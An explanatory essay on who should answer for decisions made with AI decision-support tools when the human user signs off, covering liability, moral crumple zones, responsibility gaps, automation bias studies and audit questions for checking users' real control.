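# Accountability for AI-Assisted Decisions When Users Keep the Final Say

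## The user's remaining control and the accountability problem

Decision support is software that gives a person a recommendation, score or alert but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use it to identify patients who may be getting worse, employers to rank job applicants, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will appear for trial. The user is the person who receives the output and makes or signs the decision, such as a doctor or caseworker. The developer designs, trains and supplies the system. The deploying organisation buys or builds it, puts it into use, and employs or directs the users. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

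Medicine leaves the final decision to clinicians partly because of cost and regulation. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, point out that a product positioned as clinical support reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one positioned as diagnostic, and that guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a health professional to take the final decision. In the standard design they describe, the software takes in electronic patient data and issues a recommendation. The clinician weighs it against everything else known about the patient and accepts or replaces it.

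Residual control is whatever the user can still change once others have fixed the system, its defaults, the workflow and the available time. Economists use the related term "residual control rights" for the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. The amount of control varies widely, as *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a route planner. One version offers the driver a single route to accept or reject, which the paper classes as trivial monitoring. Another offers several routes to choose from, and a third works through the trip with the driver, from where and when to travel down to the number of stops. All three drivers have the final say, but only the third has much influence over the options.

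Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. With decision support, this duty tends to fall to the user, whose name is on the decision, even though the developer and the deploying organisation made many of the choices that shaped it.

### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment matters. In an invented example, a hospital uses software that calculates a sepsis risk score from each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A nurse or doctor decides what to do about each alert. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. The software flags 40 of them, misses 10, and raises 95 false alarms.

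| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No sepsis | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the 135 alerts are correct. A nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would be right seven times in ten but would miss 40 patients with sepsis. The absence of an alert is much more reliable, since only 10 of the 865 unflagged patients (1.2%) have sepsis. Responsibility for those ten is hard to assign because nobody receives a recommendation about them. Staff formally keep the final say over their care too, but nothing on the screen prompts them to use it.

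### Four kinds of accountability

Suppose one of the 50 dies untreated. Several bodies may want an explanation, and they ask for different things.

Legal accountability means answering to a court, usually through liability, the legal duty to pay or answer for harm. In a negligence case, the court compares the defendant's conduct with the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent professional would have done. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most US states health care providers remain the liable party when something goes wrong with an AI tool they are using.

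Professional accountability is owed to the user's profession. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, give the example of British "fitness to practice" hearings, which can remove a clinician from the register and so end their career. Managerial accountability is owed to the employer, who sets targets, reviews performance and can discipline or dismiss the user. Regulatory accountability is owed to the public authorities that supervise products and institutions, which can make demands of the hospital and the developer as well as the individual. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, makes nearly the same distinctions, between legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight.

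These kinds of accountability can lead to different outcomes. A hospital might discipline the nurse for ignoring a protocol while a court finds that any competent nurse would have done the same. They also apply unevenly. Professional and managerial accountability affect the nurse every working day but hardly affect the developer, who belongs to no comparable profession and answers to the hospital only through a contract. Smith and colleagues point out that professional regulation can weed out poor clinicians but has no equivalent for poor software companies.

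They also separate two senses of responsibility that ordinary speech does not distinguish. Prospective responsibility is a duty to be carried out, such as a doctor's duty of care. Retrospective responsibility is responsibility for something already done or left undone, judged against a standard. An organisation that never settles what people's duties are will have trouble judging their conduct afterwards, because it will have no agreed standard to apply.

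### When is it fair to hold someone responsible?

Holding a person accountable for a harm usually requires that their conduct contributed to it, that they knew or could reasonably have foreseen what might follow, and that they could have acted otherwise. A ready-made recommendation weakens all three conditions for the user, though by different amounts.

Contribution is the easiest to show and the easiest to exaggerate. If a nurse dismisses an alert on a patient who does have sepsis, the record shows the dismissal. It also shows, less visibly, the choice of threshold and the 95 false alarms that taught her to expect another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* attributes the difficulty to how modern work distributes tasks among people and technical components that affect one another, which makes it hard to trace a direct line from one agent to one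 victim. Chiodo and colleagues describe a further trade-off, which they regard as unavoidable. When the human only approves or rejects, an investigator can see at once what the human did but learns little about how the system reached its output. When human and system pass the work back and forth, the investigator can inspect the intermediate steps, but it becomes much harder to tell which of them decided the result. The simple cases therefore call for caution, because a human decision that is easy to find may still be a small part of the cause.

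An opaque system limits the user's knowledge more than their control. A doctor who doubts a colleague's advice can ask for the reasoning and follow it. Smith and colleagues argue that a doctor cannot do this with an opaque system, and that it is odd to expect doctors to catch its errors when the hospital bought it because it supposedly detects what they cannot. Forming a judgement first and then checking it against the system helps only if the two agree. If they disagree, either may be wrong, and the doctor cannot examine the system's reasons. Lawton and colleagues imagine a program that recommends diabetes treatment and is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The clinician may not know this, because the flaw is in the training data.

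Smith and colleagues concede that the argument is weaker if systems can explain their outputs in terms a clinician can use, but they doubt this will happen as systems grow more complex. The argument also applies unevenly within a single decision. The hospital can tell its nurses that about 30% of alerts are right, but they can't use that figure to pick out the 40 true ones. Observing the patient sometimes helps, because a nurse who finds him confused and breathless knows something that may not be in the record the software reads. Her responsibility is strongest for signs she could observe that were unavailable to the software.

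Smith and colleagues describe how users can lose some of their ability to act otherwise even when they may always override the system. An official body such as NICE, which advises the British health service on treatments, says a system may be used. The hospital buys access and expects staff to use it, the doctor's insurer expects the same, and the patient asks for it. The doctor may still refuse, but refusing has become hard. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output or lack of output without enough checking, narrows the choice further. Smith and colleagues think developers clearly meet the freedom-of-action condition for responsibility, because nobody compels a company to build a clinical product.

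### The moral crumple zone

Users often take the blame however little control they had. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the nearest person.

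One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much was left, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, wrongly concluded there was too much, and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble began, but early headlines blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic causes but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

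The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows the mechanism more clearly. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself then leads to an accident, the pilot is the only component that can have failed. Decision support invites the same reasoning, because if the software only advises, a wrong decision is by definition someone else's.

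Operators in these stories do make mistakes, and the concept does not require them to be innocent. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, about the length of a human reaction. The operator had been looking down for six seconds, allegedly at a phone. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in braking feature, which, Elish notes, would probably have stopped the car. Criminal liability fell on the operator and not on the company, despite its faulty software and poor safety culture.

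Elish studied mostly American press coverage and official reports, and did not examine legal liability. In her counterexample, the press blamed the computer after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 delivered massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents came to light slowly, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Crumple zones form most readily in the first days after a public disaster, before anyone has examined the machine.

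Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to English law and fear that the clinician will become a "liability sink". They reason that a claimant's lawyer would sensibly sue the doctor, because a claim against the developer means proving a defect in opaque software, which is slow and expensive. A claim against the doctor is an ordinary negligence case, and the doctor's employer, who can pay, is also liable. This vicarious liability spares the doctor the bill but not the finding of fault, which the court must make before it can hold the employer liable. They base this prediction on incentives and cite no judgments against doctors who followed AI advice. Some doctors expect the same outcome. When asked who would answer for a flawed recommendation, a psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* replied that "it's still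 going to be the doctor".

### The responsibility gap

Elish assumes that somebody else deserved more of the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines there may be no such person. He starts from the normal case, in which responsibility goes with control. A manufacturer specifies what a device will do, and the operator who uses it within that specification takes on responsibility for the results. The operator is therefore responsible if a candle burns the house down in ordinary use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

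Learning machines break this chain. Their behaviour changes in use, through trial and error, so the manufacturer can no longer predict it, and the operator never received a reliable specification. Matthias's example is a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Neither the programmer nor the building's owner did anything wrong, so blaming either would be unjust. The responsibility gap is this situation, in which there is a loss but no one who can justly be blamed for it.

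The remedy for a moral crumple zone is to move blame from the user to the people who had more control. In a true responsibility gap, there is nobody to move it to, so society can only spread the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance for accidents without fault. The two can also occur together, since Elish observes that operators absorb responsibility precisely where such gaps arise.

Matthias discussed human sign-off in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. He called having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it the "trivial solution". He dismissed it because the machine was meant for places with no expert and would be pointless if every machine could have one. Hospitals have since provided both the machine and the expert. But Matthias also held that people cannot supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over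 them, and it can have that advantage even when a doctor is present. A signature formally closes the responsibility gap, but whether it does so fairly depends on how much control the signer still has.

A second reply is that many apparent gaps are duties that nobody assigned. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* criticizes writers on the subject, including Matthias, for presenting the gap as an inevitable result of complex technology. Agyei uses "accountability vacuum" for cases where the law exists but nobody has clearly assigned, or consistently done, the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical system. *AI and Responsibility* (2025) goes further and finds many responsible people where others see none. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, attribute the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to any advanced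 technology.

For decision support this reply is largely right. Anyone who tested the sepsis alert beforehand could have predicted that it would miss about one case in five, though nobody could have predicted which ten patients it would miss. Matthias thought such statistics useless for assigning responsibility because they guarantee nothing about the single case. But they are enough to create duties to tell the staff, keep screening unflagged patients and reconsider the threshold. If no one did these things, the ten missed cases can be traced to human decisions. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association takes a similar approach in a brief that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. A gap in the strict sense remains possible where everyone did all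 that could reasonably be asked and a patient died anyway, but such deaths occurred long before medicine used software.

### Why keep a human answerable

Elish does not excuse users altogether, even when they have little control. She thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. But she objects to taking "human error" to mean the operator's error and never the designer's. Smith and colleagues add that a company that can sell an imperfect system without fear of liability has little incentive to improve it beyond what profit requires.

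Being answerable for a harm is different from deserving blame for it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend "strict moral answerability", under which a person who had an earlier opportunity to take precautions can owe others an explanation regardless of fault. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) holds that people can also choose to make themselves answerable, even after the harm has occurred. Baum and colleagues have in mind someone who sets the terms on which an AI agent will act, so their principle fits the managers who approved the sepsis alert better than the nurse who encountered it on a night shift. The managers could have tested the alert, staffed for it or declined it. The nurse had a few minutes with the patient and can fairly be asked to explain what she did in that time.

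Naming a responsible person does not by itself make that person attentive. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving cars in which drivers who trusted the system more had less of the awareness they would need to take back control. Respondents said overall that they accepted responsibility while the system was driving, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over when something went wrong. Those were stated intentions, and a ward at night is a different setting. But a hospital that relies on the nurse's signature as its safeguard is assuming that someone who accepts responsibility will be ready to intervene, and that assumption failed among the drivers.

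## Checking how much control the user really has

A hospital that relies on a nurse's signature as a safeguard can check beforehand how much protection it gives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 for a person overseeing an AI system. The person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when it needs changing, control over their own conduct (they are not exhausted or drunk, for instance), and intentions that fit the role. An auditor would find these hard to check directly. For example, an auditor can't inspect a nurse's intentions but can ask what happened to the last nurse who overrode the system. The six questions below turn the conditions into things that someone can look up, time or test.

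| Question | Evidence that answers it | What a "no" means for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: may the user depart from the advice? | Written policy, managers' actual instructions, past overrides | Whoever withheld the authority answers for the decision |
| Information: does the user have relevant facts that the system lacks? | The system's inputs compared with what the user can see or ask | The user's agreement adds little; those who approved the system answer for its advice |
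| Time: can the user review every case properly? | Cases times minutes per review, against minutes available | The organisation answers for the cases nobody could review |
| Competence: could the user judge such a case unaided? | Training records, results on test cases | The organisation answers for giving this person the task |
| Cost: can the user afford to override? | Extra paperwork, targets, treatment of people who overrode | Whoever imposed the cost shares responsibility for the user's compliance |
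| Noticing: does anything show the user that this piece of advice is wrong? | Detection rates when testers plant errors | Missing the error is weak evidence of carelessness; those who could have tested for it must explain |

The answers depend on the shift and the type of case, so it makes sense to ask about sepsis alerts at night on a particular ward rather than about "the alert system" as a whole. They should come from records and observation, because a policy document covers only part of the first question. If any answer is "no", the hospital should not assume that the user controlled the outcome. For example, a nurse may have authority but no time to exercise it. However, a "no" seldom excuses everything the user did. The hospital should run the check before the software goes live and repeat it whenever staffing, the threshold or the software changes.

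### Authority and the cost of using it

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person got. Advisors could change the category but rarely did. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the reported reasons. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Advisors had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when or how to override. The screen made it hard to judge whether a category suited the job seeker. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

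Advisors in the offices with a ban had no authority to change a category, regardless of the national rules. Advisors in other offices had the authority but were short of time, competence or both. The low rate of changes is therefore weak evidence of whether advisors agreed with the algorithm, and an advisor who left a wrong category unchanged was often doing what the office required.

Targets can also discourage staff from overriding a system. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to stop a bad one, but management wanted volume, and many processed notices without a proper review. An experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, described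 in the same paper, suggests that staff may put their employer's interests first without being told to. Of the 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals who took part, some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one without that design. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had spelled those interests out.

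Smaller burdens on users who reject the AI's advice are easier to miss. If dismissing a sepsis alert requires a written reason and accepting it takes one click, a busy nurse has an incentive to accept it just to save time. Requiring a reason may still be worthwhile, but the hospital should count that incentive as a drawback.

### Information and competence

A nurse at the bedside may have information the software lacks but not give it proper weight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight relative to the other factors a judge is supposed to consider, generally without realising it. So besides confirming that users had information of their own, an auditor should look for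 cases in which it changed the decision.

Users need to be competent with both the task and the tool, and organisations often neglect the tool. In another study Green cites, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were, though the officers may have been good at police work. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a scale that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, and the EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret its scores. A nurse who wrongly believes that most sepsis alerts are correct also misunderstands her tool, and the hospital can correct her with one sentence.

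### Time

Time is the easiest of the six to measure. Suppose a proper review of a sepsis alert takes six minutes: the nurse reads the chart, examines the patient and decides whether to call a doctor. The 135 alerts then need

135 × 6 = 810 minutes,

or thirteen and a half hours. If staffing on the ward leaves 405 minutes for this work, staff can properly review half of the alerts, whatever the policy says. They can give some alerts six minutes and others none, or give each one three minutes and review none of them properly.

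Under the first option, if staff take the alerts in no particular order, only about 20 of the 40 patients with sepsis get a full review. Most of the shortage comes from the 95 false alarms, which take up 570 of the 810 minutes. The hospital could add staff, find a faster review that still works, or raise the threshold, which would cut the alerts but miss more than ten patients. It could also show staff the risk score behind each alert so that they start with the highest. These are all management decisions. A nurse can fairly be asked to explain the order in which she saw patients, but not why some reviews were left undone, since they needed 810 minutes and she had 405.

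The calculation also leaves out the 865 patients with no alert. Spending one minute on each would take longer than all the alert reviews combined. A hospital that says its staff "remain responsible" for unflagged patients should be able to show that staff have that time. Totals can also be misleading, because alerts may arrive together at the start of a shift.

Faas and colleagues deliberately put experts under time pressure, giving psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some had a better experience when they concentrated on borderline grades or on the kinds of mistake the system was likely to make. An organisation that can't fund a full review can still tell its staff which cases to check first, and it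 is then accountable for that choice.

### Do people notice wrong advice?

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known medical experiment on this in 2023, asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a simulated rating that the radiologists were told came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones. Very experienced readers did much better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, since nobody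 was using a real product.

Researchers have since used language models to run such tests more realistically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group was offered unaltered recommendations, while the other was offered a set in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

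Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages probably understate the harm of a wrong recommendation, because the advice contained no error in half of the second group's cases. If the whole loss came from the other half, it was about 28 points per case.

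These doctors would have done well on most of the six questions. They could ignore the advice without penalty, they had training, and they had twelve and a half minutes per case, twice what the sepsis review needs. But nothing showed them which recommendations were wrong. This is a strong reason to ask separately whether users can notice wrong advice, rather than assume that time and training will ensure they do.

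The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, made that comparison, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The same review reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify, where a check matters most.

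Explanations might supply the missing sign. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats or no advice at all. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, their answer matched it in about 30% of cases, much the same as with a bare diagnosis. With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, the match with the wrong top answer rose to between 63% and 80%, although doctors are trained to think in such lists. (A match doesn't prove that the radiologist followed the model, since both may have made the same mistake.)

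The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than the headline figure suggests, because advice in that format was also correct more often (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis). Spitzer and colleagues still found a benefit after adjusting for correctness, but it disappeared when they kept only the cases on which every format was equally right or equally wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse after biased output from a model, and that showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect, though its estimates are very imprecise.

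The evidence for a direct warning is stronger. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained doctors into two groups. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three with planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, averaged from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but it shows that the ability to notice errors depends partly on what the organisation puts on the screen, which means someone must also be accountable for the three models that produce the warning.

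*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies in this field use written cases, which offer fewer clues than real patients and involve fewer interruptions than work on a ward. Planting errors in half the cases is also unrealistic, and it may well make doctors look better at catching errors than they would be in practice, because people find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports experiments in which people came to rely more over time on systems that simply gave the answer. When the system later went wrong, those people were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

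A hospital therefore needs to test its own staff on its own system. The EDPS recommends as a model the method used in airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. Planted errors like these can show whether staff catch the system's mistakes, which agreement rates alone can't. For example, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate would be alarming if the system were right 70% of the time, but reassuring if it were right 95% of the time and officers were catching the rest.

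### The control problem

Researchers found the same pattern in pilots and plant operators long before language models existed. People who supervise a reliable system tend to become complacent and stop checking it, which is known as the "control problem". As the system improves, errors become rarer, the supervisor has less to do, and attention drifts. The machine may also work faster than anyone can follow, and people can't watch for rare events for long, come to trust what has always worked, and lose their own skills. Smith and colleagues object that doctors are expected to check a system bought to outperform them. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, had already raised the same objection about operators in general.

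The problem is worst with systems that are usually right but still make errors that matter. People stay alert around a machine that often fails, and a lack of oversight does little harm when a machine almost never fails. Most of the sepsis software's alerts are false, so nurses are unlikely to become complacent about them, though they may well start dismissing them. But the software is almost always right when it gives no alert. The control problem therefore applies mainly to patients without an alert, who include the ten missed cases, and training nurses to think critically about alerts will not help those patients.

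### Can a requirement for oversight make things worse?

Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". His first objection to these policies is that most of the research he reviews, including field studies of overrides, suggests that people can't reliably do any of the three jobs the policies give them.

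The second objection is that if the oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it makes a flawed system look safe and helps an agency to adopt it. The rule also lets the agency and the vendor promote the algorithm as better than human judgement, yet blame the official, as a "moral crumple zone", when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said the technology was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had done a poor job, but someone else had decided to give them a tool with that error rate.

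Green finds the same evasion in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify using it. He also criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign. In his view, if officials must often override a system to make it safe, the agency should fix it or stop using it.

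Green proposes that agencies justify in writing both the algorithm and the planned form of oversight, with evidence that the oversight works, and get public approval before using either. He says it is an open question whether better oversight is possible, and mentions that asking people for their own judgement before they see the algorithm's can help.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. But they argue that oversight should be judged by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and that much of it is the job of people other than the user. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over weeks and can retrain the system or change the workflow, and from compliance oversight, which enforces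 legal and contractual duties. In the sepsis example, a nurse reviewing alerts can't discover that the software misses one patient in five, but a safety officer can by comparing a month of diagnoses with a month of alerts.

This answers part of Green's case, because the experiments he relies on mostly concern one person judging one output and provide little evidence about a safety officer with a month of data. However, Gaube and colleagues offer a framework with worked illustrations but no trial showing that it reduces harm, so Green's demand for evidence is still unmet. The two positions are close on accountability, since both require the organisation to show that its oversight works, which a hospital can't do by pointing to the signature on the chart. They differ most over systems that should not be in use at all. In Green's view, no arrangement of overseers could have made the Detroit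 system acceptable.

### Three ways to put a human in the loop

How much a user can change also depends on where the system asks for their input. The earlier route planner example comes from Chiodo and colleagues, who define its three versions mathematically. They start from the oracle machine, which in the theory of computation is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. If every answer leads to the same set, the person is consulted but has no influence.

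| Arrangement | Real questions to the human | Equivalent in computation theory | The sepsis software built this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the human can only stop the process | Total function | It orders the standard treatment unless the nurse cancels |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer is the result | Many-one reduction | It raises an alert and the nurse decides what to do |
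| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | Turing reduction | It asks what she observes, recalculates, and asks again |

The terms in the third column describe how much of the work the machine leaves to the person. A total function gives an output for every input with no outside help. In a many-one reduction, the machine converts the problem into a single question and uses the answer as its output. In a Turing reduction, the machine can send more than one question, and each can depend on earlier answers.

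Arrangements that are mathematically equivalent can be very different to use. In theory, answering twenty yes-or-no questions in a fixed order is no more than an endpoint action, because it amounts to one choice from a list of every possible combination of answers. But that list would have over a million entries (2²⁰), and no driver or nurse could choose from it.

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They expect trivial monitoring to suffer most from fatigue, automation bias and people who lack the courage to press stop. Endpoint action depends entirely on one judgement, which a confusing screen can ruin. Involved interaction gives people the most influence, but it can tire them, and a long series of small exchanges may hardly affect the result. The groups come from consultations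 with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which the researchers then compared with the literature, so they make a useful checklist but don't show how common each failure is.

The classification describes how much control a system permits, but actual use can involve less. A system might ask the nurse ten questions and ignore her answers. An auditor can test for that by changing the answers and seeing whether the output changes. It is harder to detect when a nurse could choose freely but always accepts the first option, a problem that has already come up in law.

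### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan.

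Chiodo and colleagues describe this as an endpoint action that the court treated as trivial monitoring. The lender could choose, but in practice the score determined its decision. They argue that SCHUFA could have avoided the breach with an involved interaction that interrupted the habit of deferring to the score. That would work only if the lender's staff gave answers that changed the outcome.

The ruling also narrows a loophole that Green had criticised, under which almost any nominal human involvement seemed enough to escape Article 22. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The court set no percentage for "strongly", so a dispute is likely to depend on the kind of evidence needed to answer the six questions, such as how long staff had for each application, what else they knew about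 the applicant, and what happened when they disagreed with the score. The ruling concerns data protection and doesn't settle who must pay compensation when a wrong score causes harm. But a company that supplies scores can no longer assume that a decision is entirely the customer's because the customer signed it off.

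## Deciding when the user may override the system

An organisation that leaves the final decision to its staff still has to decide how they may depart from the system's advice. It can show the advice before or after staff form their own view, make overriding easy or difficult, and let some cases go through with no human decision. These choices affect how many errors get through and what the organisation can fairly ask staff to explain.

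### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Workload | Who can fairly be held to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides first, then sees the advice | Gives two independent opinions, though users may cling to their own | Highest: a full judgement on every case, then a second look at disagreements | The user for the first judgement; the organisation too if wrong advice changed it |
| Advice on request | Improves only the cases in which users ask | Low | The user for not asking when a competent colleague would have; the organisation for cases that gave no reason to ask |
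| Advice as the default, with free override | Close to the system's own | Low | The organisation for the default; the user for ignoring signs they could see |
| Override only with a reason or a second signature | Stops careless overrides and some good ones | Low for agreeing, high for overriding | The user for the reason given; a supervisor who refuses an override for the resulting decision |
| Automatic decision with appeal | The system's own, apart from errors that someone appeals | Lowest, until appeals arrive | The organisation for the decision; the reviewer only for the appeals they hear |

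Deciding before seeing the system's advice protects users from its influence, which can be strong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants who saw a statistical model's forecast and could use it as they liked ended up 8.2 percentile points away from it on average, while those who forecast without seeing it ended up 18.7 points away. The model's influence helped them because it forecast better than most of them did. Deciding first therefore suits work in which users know things the system doesn't, but it can reduce accuracy where the system is better. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, also warn that people may anchor on their own first guess. For an investigator, the great advantage of deciding first is a record of what the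 doctor thought unaided and whether the advice changed it.

Advice on request depends on users knowing when they need it. It can't replace a sepsis alert, which is meant to flag patients nobody is worried about.

A default recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no information about the case. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. According to McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. Consistent with this, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*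 that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct. An organisation that sets a default reduces the blame on everyone who follows it, so it too should be accountable for the default.

If an override needs a second signature, the second signer may trust the tool more than the user does. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool for immigration detention that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers then overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release. An organisation that requires a second signature should record supervisors' refusals as carefully as users' overrides.

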